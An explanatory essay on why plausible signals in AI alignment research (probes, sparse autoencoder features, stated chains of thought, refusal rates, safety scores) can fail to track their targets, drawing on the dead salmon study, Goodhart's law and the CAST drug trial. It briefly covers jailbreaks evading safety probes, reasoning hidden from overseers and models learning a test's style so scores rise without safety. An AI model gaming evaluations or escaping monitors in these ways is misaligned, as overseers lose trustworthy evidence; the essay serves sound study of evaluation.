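# Plausible signals that do not track their target: a recurring failure in AI alignment research

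## Signals, targets and causes

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Researchers can seldom directly observe what they most want to know, such as why a language model gave a certain answer or how it would act in an emergency. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as patterns in the numbers a model computes, the reasons it writes down, the share of dangerous requests it refuses, and its score on a safety test. This evidence can look relevant but have no causal link to what people take it to show, or have a link that breaks when conditions change. The best-known illustration of this problem comes from neuroscience.

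Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reported a brain scan of a fish that "was not alive at the time of scanning". They placed the salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. An fMRI analysis divides the scanned volume into small cubes called voxels and runs a separate statistical test on each one. In the salmon, 16 of 8,064 voxels showed a significant response to the photographs, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

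The significance threshold was p < 0.001, so noise alone should produce about eight false positives in the 8,064 tests. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that resemble an active brain region. Corrections for multiple comparisons make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. When Bennett and colleagues applied two such corrections, no voxel remained significant, even after they relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%.

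The salmon analysis compared photographs with rest, so it did not isolate a response to emotion, although popular retellings describe one. Many fMRI studies at the time did correct for multiple comparisons, although the same retellings blame the whole field for failing to. In the journal article of the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted 193 of 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, or 74%, that made the correction, but only 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the target was "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics".

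*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, where several popular methods return sensible-looking explanations even from networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests is the easy part of the fix. The paper separately discusses a harder problem, a mismatch between what someone measures and what they claim it shows. Even if a flawless scan of a living brain showed one region responding to the photographs, it would not establish that the region recognises emotions.

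A *signal* is anything that people observe and use as evidence about something else, such as an active voxel, a test score or a stated reason. The *target* is what they take the signal to show. A signal is *causally inert* when changing it would not change the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A *lookalike signal* seems relevant to people, or scores well on a usual metric, but does not track its target. The salmon's sixteen voxels were lookalikes because the dead fish had no thoughts for them to track. An inert signal can still track its target, as a barometer does when its reading helps predict the weather even though moving the needle would not change the weather.

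### Prediction, causation and stability

When air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm arrives soon after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes this example from Richard Jeffrey, who used it in 1969. Someone watching the barometer might make any of three claims about it.

One is that the reading predicts the storm. This is true, and anyone can check it by comparing past readings with past weather.

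The claim that the barometer reading causes the storm is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. If an experimenter sets the dial by hand to random values, unrelated to the actual pressure, the correlation between dial and storm disappears. Papineau (1978) compares the barometer's fall with the condensation of water vapour, which also comes before the rain. Rain would have followed the pressure drop even if the barometer had not fallen, whereas without condensation there would have been no rain.

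The last claim is that the reading will still predict storms when conditions change. If the barometer is carried up a mountain, its reading falls even under a clear sky, because air pressure drops with height. The instrument still measures pressure correctly, but using it to predict storms assumed that it would stay at the same height. Nobody had to state that assumption while the barometer hung on the same wall. Genuine causes can also depend on conditions, as when striking a match lights it in a dry room but not in a wet one.

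A barometer does not cause the weather, but a forecaster can still use it to predict rain for as long as conditions hold. The failure comes when somebody uses a signal like this for a claim it cannot support, for instance that holding the needle up would prevent rain.

### Signals inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and computes its output from them. These intermediate numbers are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in them. In one of the simplest designs, the probe multiplies the activations **x**ⱼ at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a set of learned weights **w**, and averages over the n tokens of the text:

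score = (1/n) Σⱼ **w**·**x**ⱼ

If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the text.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. Like a barometer, such a probe only has to predict, in this case which prompts are harmful, so the direction **w** need not play any part in how Gemini answers. The difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One reason is that a few harmful lines in a long document barely change an average over its tokens. A redesigned probe that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens did better on long prompts, but jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, remained a problem.

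A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does not start from a chosen concept. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary, and researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The label rests on correlation, just as a probe's accuracy does. To find out whether the model uses what a probe or feature picks up, someone has to move the needle by hand, and there are three common ways to do so:

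- *Ablation* removes a component or direction from the activations.
- *Steering* adds a chosen direction to them.
- *Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, explain patching by analogy with debugging. A programmer pauses two runs of a program at the same point, copies a variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first continue. If the first run then produces the second run's output, the variable controls the output.

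Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), an informal collection of research notes, describes two features that became active on the same word when a model was asked the colour of grass. Both had top examples about green, and both promoted green-related words. Turning one down changed the answer from green to red, while turning the other down had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, turning that feature down changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. A feature that has no effect on one behaviour may therefore matter a good deal to another. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for probes, whose most heavily weighted features overlapped only weakly with the features to which the model's output was sensitive.

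Whether a signal appears to be a cause can also depend on how it is changed. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found SAE features in a small synthetic model that had exactly zero effect when ablated but steered the model precisely. Some behaviour is *overdetermined*, meaning that several causes are present and each is sufficient alone, so removing one changes nothing. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence that the ablated part is inert than it first appears.

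In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to explain how much each kind of evidence supports. If a probe can tell from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If adding a direction makes the model refuse, that intervention works under the tested conditions, but it may not be the mechanism the model normally uses, and it may fail against a new jailbreak. A claim that some change *would have* made the model refuse a particular prompt needs stronger evidence still. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. They were grading verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers use partly out of habit, so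 the figure is better evidence about wording than about how many findings are wrong.

Signals with a proven causal role seem to be more stable than others only in some cases. Campos and colleagues tested this on models that judge whether code is correct. They used patching to locate the part of the activations that controls the model's verdict, then trained a probe on that part alone to predict whether the verdict was right. On the model Qwen3-Coder, when the programming language changed, this probe beat the best non-causal predictor by an average of 0.04 on AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The advantage did not carry over consistently to a second model, gpt-oss, or to a change of benchmark.

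### Stated reasons

A model's own account of its reasons is easier to read than its activations. Most current models write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. Asked how many apples John has left if he starts with five and gives two away, a model writes that 5 − 2 = 3 and then answers three. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and it may be one.

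*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example that raises doubt about whether a model's explanation reflects the cause of its answer. The model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with (A) for implausible and (B) for plausible. It chose (B) and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose (B) again, which now meant implausible, and explained that midfielders do not usually take throws. Each explanation sounds reasonable enough by itself, and neither mentions the order of the options. Together, they suggest that this order affected the answer more than anything about football did.

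Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that researchers still use for such cases. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's real reasoning. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

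Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations doesn't help establish whether they are faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people do their work isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each answer, but instead highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions. Like a barometer reading, the highlights are useful for prediction, but they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

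Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation leaves something out. A sensible question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and kind of input.

The distinction now also applies to activations, because tools can turn them into prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions seemed plausible and became more informative during training, but the training did not explicitly reward faithfulness, and the researchers used independent methods to check what the descriptions suggested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on Jacovi and Goldberg to argue that such a method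 counts as a check only if it could refute the description.

Demand for these tools is growing. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) writes that Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry about relying on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Even if everything in a chain of thought is faithful, it can omit what an overseer needed to see.

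### Refusal rates and safety scores

A *refusal rate* is the share of test prompts that a model declines to answer. When the prompts are harmful, people usually take a high rate to show that the model will not help with harm. But suppose a model declines any prompt containing the word "kill". It would refuse a would-be murderer, but also a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process, and it would explain how to poison someone if the request avoided the word. If every test prompt were a harmful request containing "kill", this model would get a perfect score. The rate would accurately measure refusals on those prompts but would not track how the model treats harmful requests in general.

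A *composite safety score* combines the results of several tests into one number. Suppose a developer averages three tests, each marked out of 100, covering politeness, factual accuracy and resistance to jailbreaks. A model that scores 95, 95 and 50 gets a composite of 80, and so does a model that scores 80 on all three. The composite hides the large difference in their resistance to jailbreaks. This puts in doubt its *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the attribute it is said to measure. "Safety" is also vague enough that two developers could choose different tests and both believe they had measured it.

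A higher score does not itself make a model safer. When developers train a model to refuse more test prompts or to raise its composite score, the danger falls only if the training changes what makes the model dangerous. If the training only teaches the model to recognise the style of the test, the score rises and the danger stays the same.

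## Why misleading signals arise: the theory

Misleading signals have a few common causes, which often act together. Something else may cause both the signal and the behaviour, or the signal may be a side effect of the computation. A researcher may have found the signal by searching through many candidates, or developers may have optimised it until it stopped tracking its target. Sometimes people see a pattern that isn't there.

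### Common causes and by-products

The barometer has the simplest structure:

air pressure → barometer reading
air pressure → storm

No arrow runs from the reading to the storm. Joshi and colleagues describe the same arrangement inside a language model. One layer's activations may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept, for example that the request mentions a weapon, which affects the later activations and the refusal by separate routes:

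mention of a weapon → later activations
mention of a weapon → refusal

More data of the same kind won't distinguish this layer from one that controls refusal, because both produce the same correlation. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the later activations while leaving everything before them unchanged.

A by-product is a special case in which the common cause is the computation itself. A car's engine makes noise, so the noise is good evidence that the engine is running, but a silencer doesn't stop the car:

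computation → answer
computation → by-product

As an extreme example, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a working language model. The neuron is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input, yet a probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from the new neuron.

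Nobody builds such neurons into real models, but the input words leave similar traces. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. The probe can already account for about 45% of the variation in location from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before further processing. Someone who probed only a later layer might conclude that this layer had computed the locations, even though much of the information was already in the embeddings. The later layers of this model did add some spatial structure, but the probe's accuracy at one layer doesn't show how much.

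### Search over many candidates

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents sentiment. She checks 100 components in each of 12 layers for a correlation with positive and negative film reviews, which makes 1,200 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find. The expected number of false alarms is therefore

1,200 × 0.05 = 60

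The causal diagram for these 60 hits doesn't contain sentiment at all:

chance → a high correlation → the reported signal

If the components share noise, as neighbouring voxels did in the salmon scan, the number of hits varies more between studies, but the average is still 60.

The problem remains when some of the components do track sentiment. Suppose 20 of the 1,200 do, and the test detects all of them. The other 1,180 produce 59 false alarms on average, so about three quarters of the 79 hits are false. The Bonferroni correction, one of the simplest remedies, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 1,200, or about 0.00004, and the chance of even one false alarm falls to 5% or less. However, the test may then miss weak but real signals.

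This remedy works only if somebody knows how many tests there were. If the researcher also tried three datasets and four ways of averaging over tokens, she ran 14,400 tests and should expect 720 chance hits, even if she reports only the last version. Correcting for probe training is harder still, because training searches a continuous range of directions that can't be counted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that when the evidence doesn't distinguish between explanations, a larger and more complex set of candidates makes a spurious one more likely.

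People also search without noticing it, for instance when they label an SAE feature. The texts on which it is most active could share a topic, a tone, a grammatical construction, a kind of author or a habit of punctuation, and a person who looks for long enough will probably find something. The label then has two causes:

model's computation → top texts → label
reader's expectations → label

If the second arrow is strong, the reader would have found an equally convincing label for a random set of texts. Joshi and colleagues cite a precedent in topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they share: human labels can give meaning to arbitrary clusters. Testing whether the label predicts when the feature will be active on new texts is a partial check. It guards against a label that fits only the texts the reader saw, but it doesn't show whether the feature has any effect.

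Readers also prefer explanations they can follow. People can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so they may choose a mistaken explanation with three parts over an accurate one with 500. Researchers then start to select explanations for readability.

### Selecting on a proxy

A *proxy* is a signal that people optimise because they can't optimise the target directly. Developers who choose between models by safety score use the score as a proxy for safety. *Goodhart's law* holds that the relationship between a proxy and its target tends to break down once people rely on it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975 about statistical regularities that governments use for control (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

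Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect measurement:

target → proxy
noise → proxy

Anyone who picks the highest proxy values picks high targets, but also lucky noise. Let the proxy be P = T + N, where the target T and the noise N are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. Then the expected target at a proxy value p is

E[T | P = p] = p × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(N))

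The fraction is the target's share of the proxy's variance. Suppose the true safety of a group of models has a standard deviation of 10 points, and a test adds noise with the same standard deviation. Both variances are 100, so the target's share is 100 / 200, or one half. A model that scores 30 points above average is expected to be only 15 points safer than average. If a better test cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 5, the share rises to 100 / 125, or 0.8, and a model with the same score is expected to be 24 points safer than average.

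Choosing from more models yields a safer one, but its score also overstates its safety by more. With the noisier test, the model with the best score among 100 such models will score about 35 points above average and be about 18 points safer than average. Among 10,000 models, the best score will be about 54 points above average, and the model will be about 27 points safer. The same arithmetic applies to the researcher who searched 1,200 components and reported the strongest, since its measured effect will probably shrink when somebody measures it again.

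*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to counter, because anyone who knows the variances can scale the score down as above. Scaling corrects the estimate, but it can't identify which model is the safest. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. When the gap between proxy and target has long tails, meaning that very large errors are not so rare, the highest scores may come mostly from errors. Optimizing the proxy further may then be useless for the target, which they call the weak form of the law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong form.

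In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the signal into a range where it no longer tracks the target as it did before. Height helps in basketball, and a scout who recruits by height alone will mostly run into regressional Goodhart and end up with tall players of middling skill. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The scout could not have predicted that from data on ordinary players. A safety score may fail in the same way when training pushes it far above the range in which anyone checked it against behaviour.

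The *adversarial* kind involves another person with different goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money.

### Acting on a good predictor

*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy itself. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades. The grades go up, but the pupils have learned nothing more, so the grades no longer measure what they learned. That mistake is easy to see, but it was much harder to see in a case from medicine.

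After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, noted that these beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes a believable mechanism. An extra beat comes before the ventricle has filled, so the heart pumps less blood, and such beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. Suppressing the beats should therefore have saved lives.

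The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Echt and colleagues randomly assigned encainide, flecainide or a placebo to 1,498 patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. The drugs therefore changed the signal as doctors wanted. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

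One diagram that fits the result is

damaged heart → extra beats
damaged heart → death
drug → fewer extra beats
drug → death, by some other route

The beats may have been only a sign of danger, like a barometer reading, but the trial doesn't prove this. Suppressing them may have helped a little while the drugs did greater harm in other ways, and the investigators reported that they did not know how the drugs killed. A drug changes more than one thing in the body, and a steering direction may change more than one thing in a model, so the result of an intervention reflects everything it changed. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's finding to many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not covered.

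### Three levels of causal claim

Doctors knew that extra beats predicted death, and they acted as if they knew that removing the beats would prevent it. These are claims of different kinds. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges such claims in three levels, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sets out:

- *Association* concerns what people can learn by watching. Patients with more extra beats die more often.
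- *Intervention* concerns what happens when someone changes something. Patients who take flecainide die more often than patients who take a placebo.
- *Counterfactual* claims concern what would have happened in a particular case. This patient, who died on flecainide, would have lived on placebo.

Evidence from one level does not settle questions on the level above. CAST, for example, is excellent evidence at the second level but can't answer questions at the third. At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on a drug would have died, so there were roughly 37 extra deaths. The trial does not show which of the patients who died would have survived without the drug.

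Joshi and colleagues use these levels to sort interpretability methods. Probes and SAE labels give evidence of association, the first level. Ablation, patching and steering belong to the second level, intervention, because they compare the model's ordinary behaviour with its behaviour after a researcher sets an activation to a chosen value. Pearl writes this kind of change with a "do" operator, as in p(refusal | do(activation = a)).

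If patching a set of components changes the output, that set is sufficient to shift the behaviour on average. Calling it *the* mechanism also implies that the model needs those components and has no other way to produce the same behaviour.

AI researchers have an advantage over doctors on third-level questions. They can run a model twice on the same prompt and change one activation in the second run, whereas a patient can't take both the drug and the placebo over the same ten months. It is still difficult to decide what else should stay fixed. Later layers may adjust to the changed activation, and Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim must specify whether those adjustments count.

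### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even an experiment at the right level may leave several explanations standing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the things that go wrong into four failure modes:

- *Estimation error.* The result depends on which data, random seed or settings the researcher happened to use, or on a missing correction for multiple tests. The 60 chance hits belong here.
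- *Misspecification.* Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for example when a researcher looks for a single direction but the model spreads the concept over a curve.
- *Non-identifiability.* Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim.* The quantity that someone measured isn't the one the claim is about, as when a probe's accuracy serves as proof that the model uses a concept.

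Ordinary statistical care deals with the first, and comparing results with a null model exposes much of the last. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four because more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

Misleading signals have two sources. *Underspecification* mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and SAEs. Many different predictors fit the same data, and nothing in the data favours the one that reflects the model's computation. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only simple probes. *Overdetermination* mainly affects methods that intervene. The model contains several sufficient causes of the same behaviour, and the remedy is to test the model with a wider range of interventions.

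In a tiny network, the input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit, meaning the set of components that produces the behaviour, by switching off everything outside a candidate set and checking whether the output stays the same. Y still equals X when either node is switched off (set to 0), so A and B each pass the test alone. The two together also pass. A researcher who prefers smaller circuits will reject the pair, which is the correct answer, and more data cannot help them choose between A and B.

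Different interventions show which explanation is correct. If we set X to 0 and force A to 1, the real network outputs 1. The explanation "only B matters" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes "only A matters" in the same way. Only the explanation that includes both A and B is consistent with both results. In this example, it is obvious which nodes to force. Finding the right interventions is hard in a large model, where a backup route may operate on some inputs and not others.

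Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how common the problem is in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. In every case they found more than one. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The result shows that an explanation can fit a network well without being the only one that does. It doesn't show how many rival explanations a large language model has, because listing them all is impossible for a model that size.

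Some uses do not require a unique explanation. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, a probe that only has to sort prompts into two classes can work even when the meaning of its direction is quite ambiguous. Ambiguity is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to edit one fact in a model without disturbing others.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

*Causal abstraction* seems to solve this problem, because it tests a whole algorithm against a network under many interventions. For example, the sentence "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to" should continue with "Anna". One algorithm for this task first records the order in which the names appear, then uses that record to choose a name. To test whether a model works this way, a researcher runs it on two sentences, takes the part of the activations thought to hold the record in the second run, and copies it into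 the first. If the model implements the algorithm, its answer should change as the algorithm's would under the same swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

The researcher doesn't know in advance which part of the activations holds the record, so they usually train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps a few of the new coordinates and converts the result back. Training adjusts the map until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts. In the standard version, the map is linear and can do little more than rotate the axes.

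Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without that limit, when the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as pieces of text can. Roughly, if each input produces its own activation, an unlimited map can work like a lookup table. It can identify both inputs from their activations and convert the swapped coordinates into some activation that gives the required answer.

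The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments flexible maps also scored well on networks that can't. On the task with the two names, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. On a simpler task about whether pairs of objects match, they exceeded 80% accuracy on small random networks. One trained model began to master the names task only around step 3,000 of training, yet an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps tracked the model's ability much better, and came close to a perfect score only once training had finished.

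A high score from a flexible map may therefore reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network does. Sutter and colleagues also found that these maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but had low accuracy when the names had not appeared in the map's training. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the model stores the information linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They know of no principled way to set that balance.

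Philosophers raised this problem before AI researchers did. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if "implementing a computation" is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the two debates and defines implementation relative to a class of permitted translations between the object and the computation. If the class is too wide, the claim that an object implements a computation becomes trivial, but if it is too narrow, it excludes real findings. For example, in one network trained to compare pairs of objects, researchers found no match between the algorithm and individual groups of neurons until they applied a rotation.

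Restricting the maps to linear ones is not enough to prevent misleading signals. Sutter and colleagues (2026) return to the inert neuron that records gender. Suppose the same layer also has a direction that controls whether the model writes "is" or "are", with −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. The gender value is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and the number value is −0.5 for both. A 45-degree rotation replaces the two values with their sum and difference, up to a scaling factor. The sum is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman", and the difference for "the man" is −0.5.

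If we now copy the sum from "the woman" into the run on "the man" and leave the difference alone, the new values convert back to 0 for gender and +0.5 for number, so the model writes "are". Swapping a woman for a man seems to have made the verb plural, so anyone who saw only the swaps would conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb. But the neuron that records gender is connected to nothing. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, in which the map joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. When they trained linear maps on real language models, they found such features in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

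The swap changes the output, so it is a real way to control the model. But this does not show that the model itself connects gender to the verb, which was the researcher's claim. It is hard to say in general when two directions are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues offer conditions that they believe are usually sufficient, but not a full definition.

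## Tests on systems that contain nothing to find

Using flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues could find an algorithm even in language models with random weights. Researchers can check for results like this by running their whole analysis on a *null model*, a system known to lack the property they are looking for, and distrusting any finding that also turns up there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for an explanation that an analysis returns from such a system. AI researchers can easily make a network that is normal except that it has learned nothing, by keeping the architecture and drawing new random weights, while neuroscientists can't do the equivalent with a brain.

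To make this a statistical test, the researcher computes the same score on the trained network and on B null models:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 null models matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. With 100 null models, p can fall to about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. The paper trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, and a probe can learn which patterns come from words like "wonderful". When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, they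 did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes straight from the words.

### Pictures that survive random weights

The best-known early use of null models in AI was to test *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the classifier's score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map.

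In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether more elaborate methods also depend on the weights. They randomised trained classifiers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps after each step. Maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, gave almost the same picture even when every weight was random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People had probably found these maps convincing because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird".

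In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the network's answer. If a saliency map of a CT scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

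Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, which multiplies gradients by the input, still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But its map also marks whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. These signs stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, which anyone judging by eye would have missed.

Later work questioned the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the results, and describes tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, for example, any map has few other places to highlight. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the outcome also depends on how researchers draw the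 random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces such failures to assumptions that the methods make but users rarely see, such as which blank or average image to compare against.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also score well because of what the probe itself has learned. Given enough examples, it may memorise that "walk" is a verb without using anything the model knows about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word a random label. "Walk" might become an adjective, and it would then be an adjective wherever it appeared. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels and compared:

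selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on random ones, while another scores 96% and 70%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 26 for the second. The second is therefore better evidence about the model.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective. The choice of measure therefore affects which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

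Control tasks have two weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. The best way to do the control task is pure memorisation, so it is not much like the real one. Control tasks also assume that only the probe can learn random labels, in which case control accuracy shouldn't depend on which network the probe reads. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one. A network that keeps words easy to tell apart probably makes random labels easier to learn, so low selectivity is not due only to the probe.

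### Neurons that seem to have one meaning

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that a single neuron in BERT may appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. The same illusion arises for linear combinations of neurons. Finding a readable pattern in a neuron therefore doesn't show that the neuron is a natural unit of the model.

The paper traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the texts that researchers use, which cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron is active on sentences about both cooking and chemistry. Researchers would label it "cooking" if they looked only at recipes and "chemistry" if they looked only at lab reports, and either label would fit every sentence they had seen.

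### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so language models now usually label them. A model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description. The same model or another then uses the description to predict how active the feature is on other texts, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's *auto-interpretability score*.

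In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several kinds of untrained ones. Some had new random weights throughout, some had random weights but kept the trained word embeddings, and some were copies of Pythia saved before training. In the main test, the judging model was given texts with certain words marked and had to decide whether the feature was active on those words.

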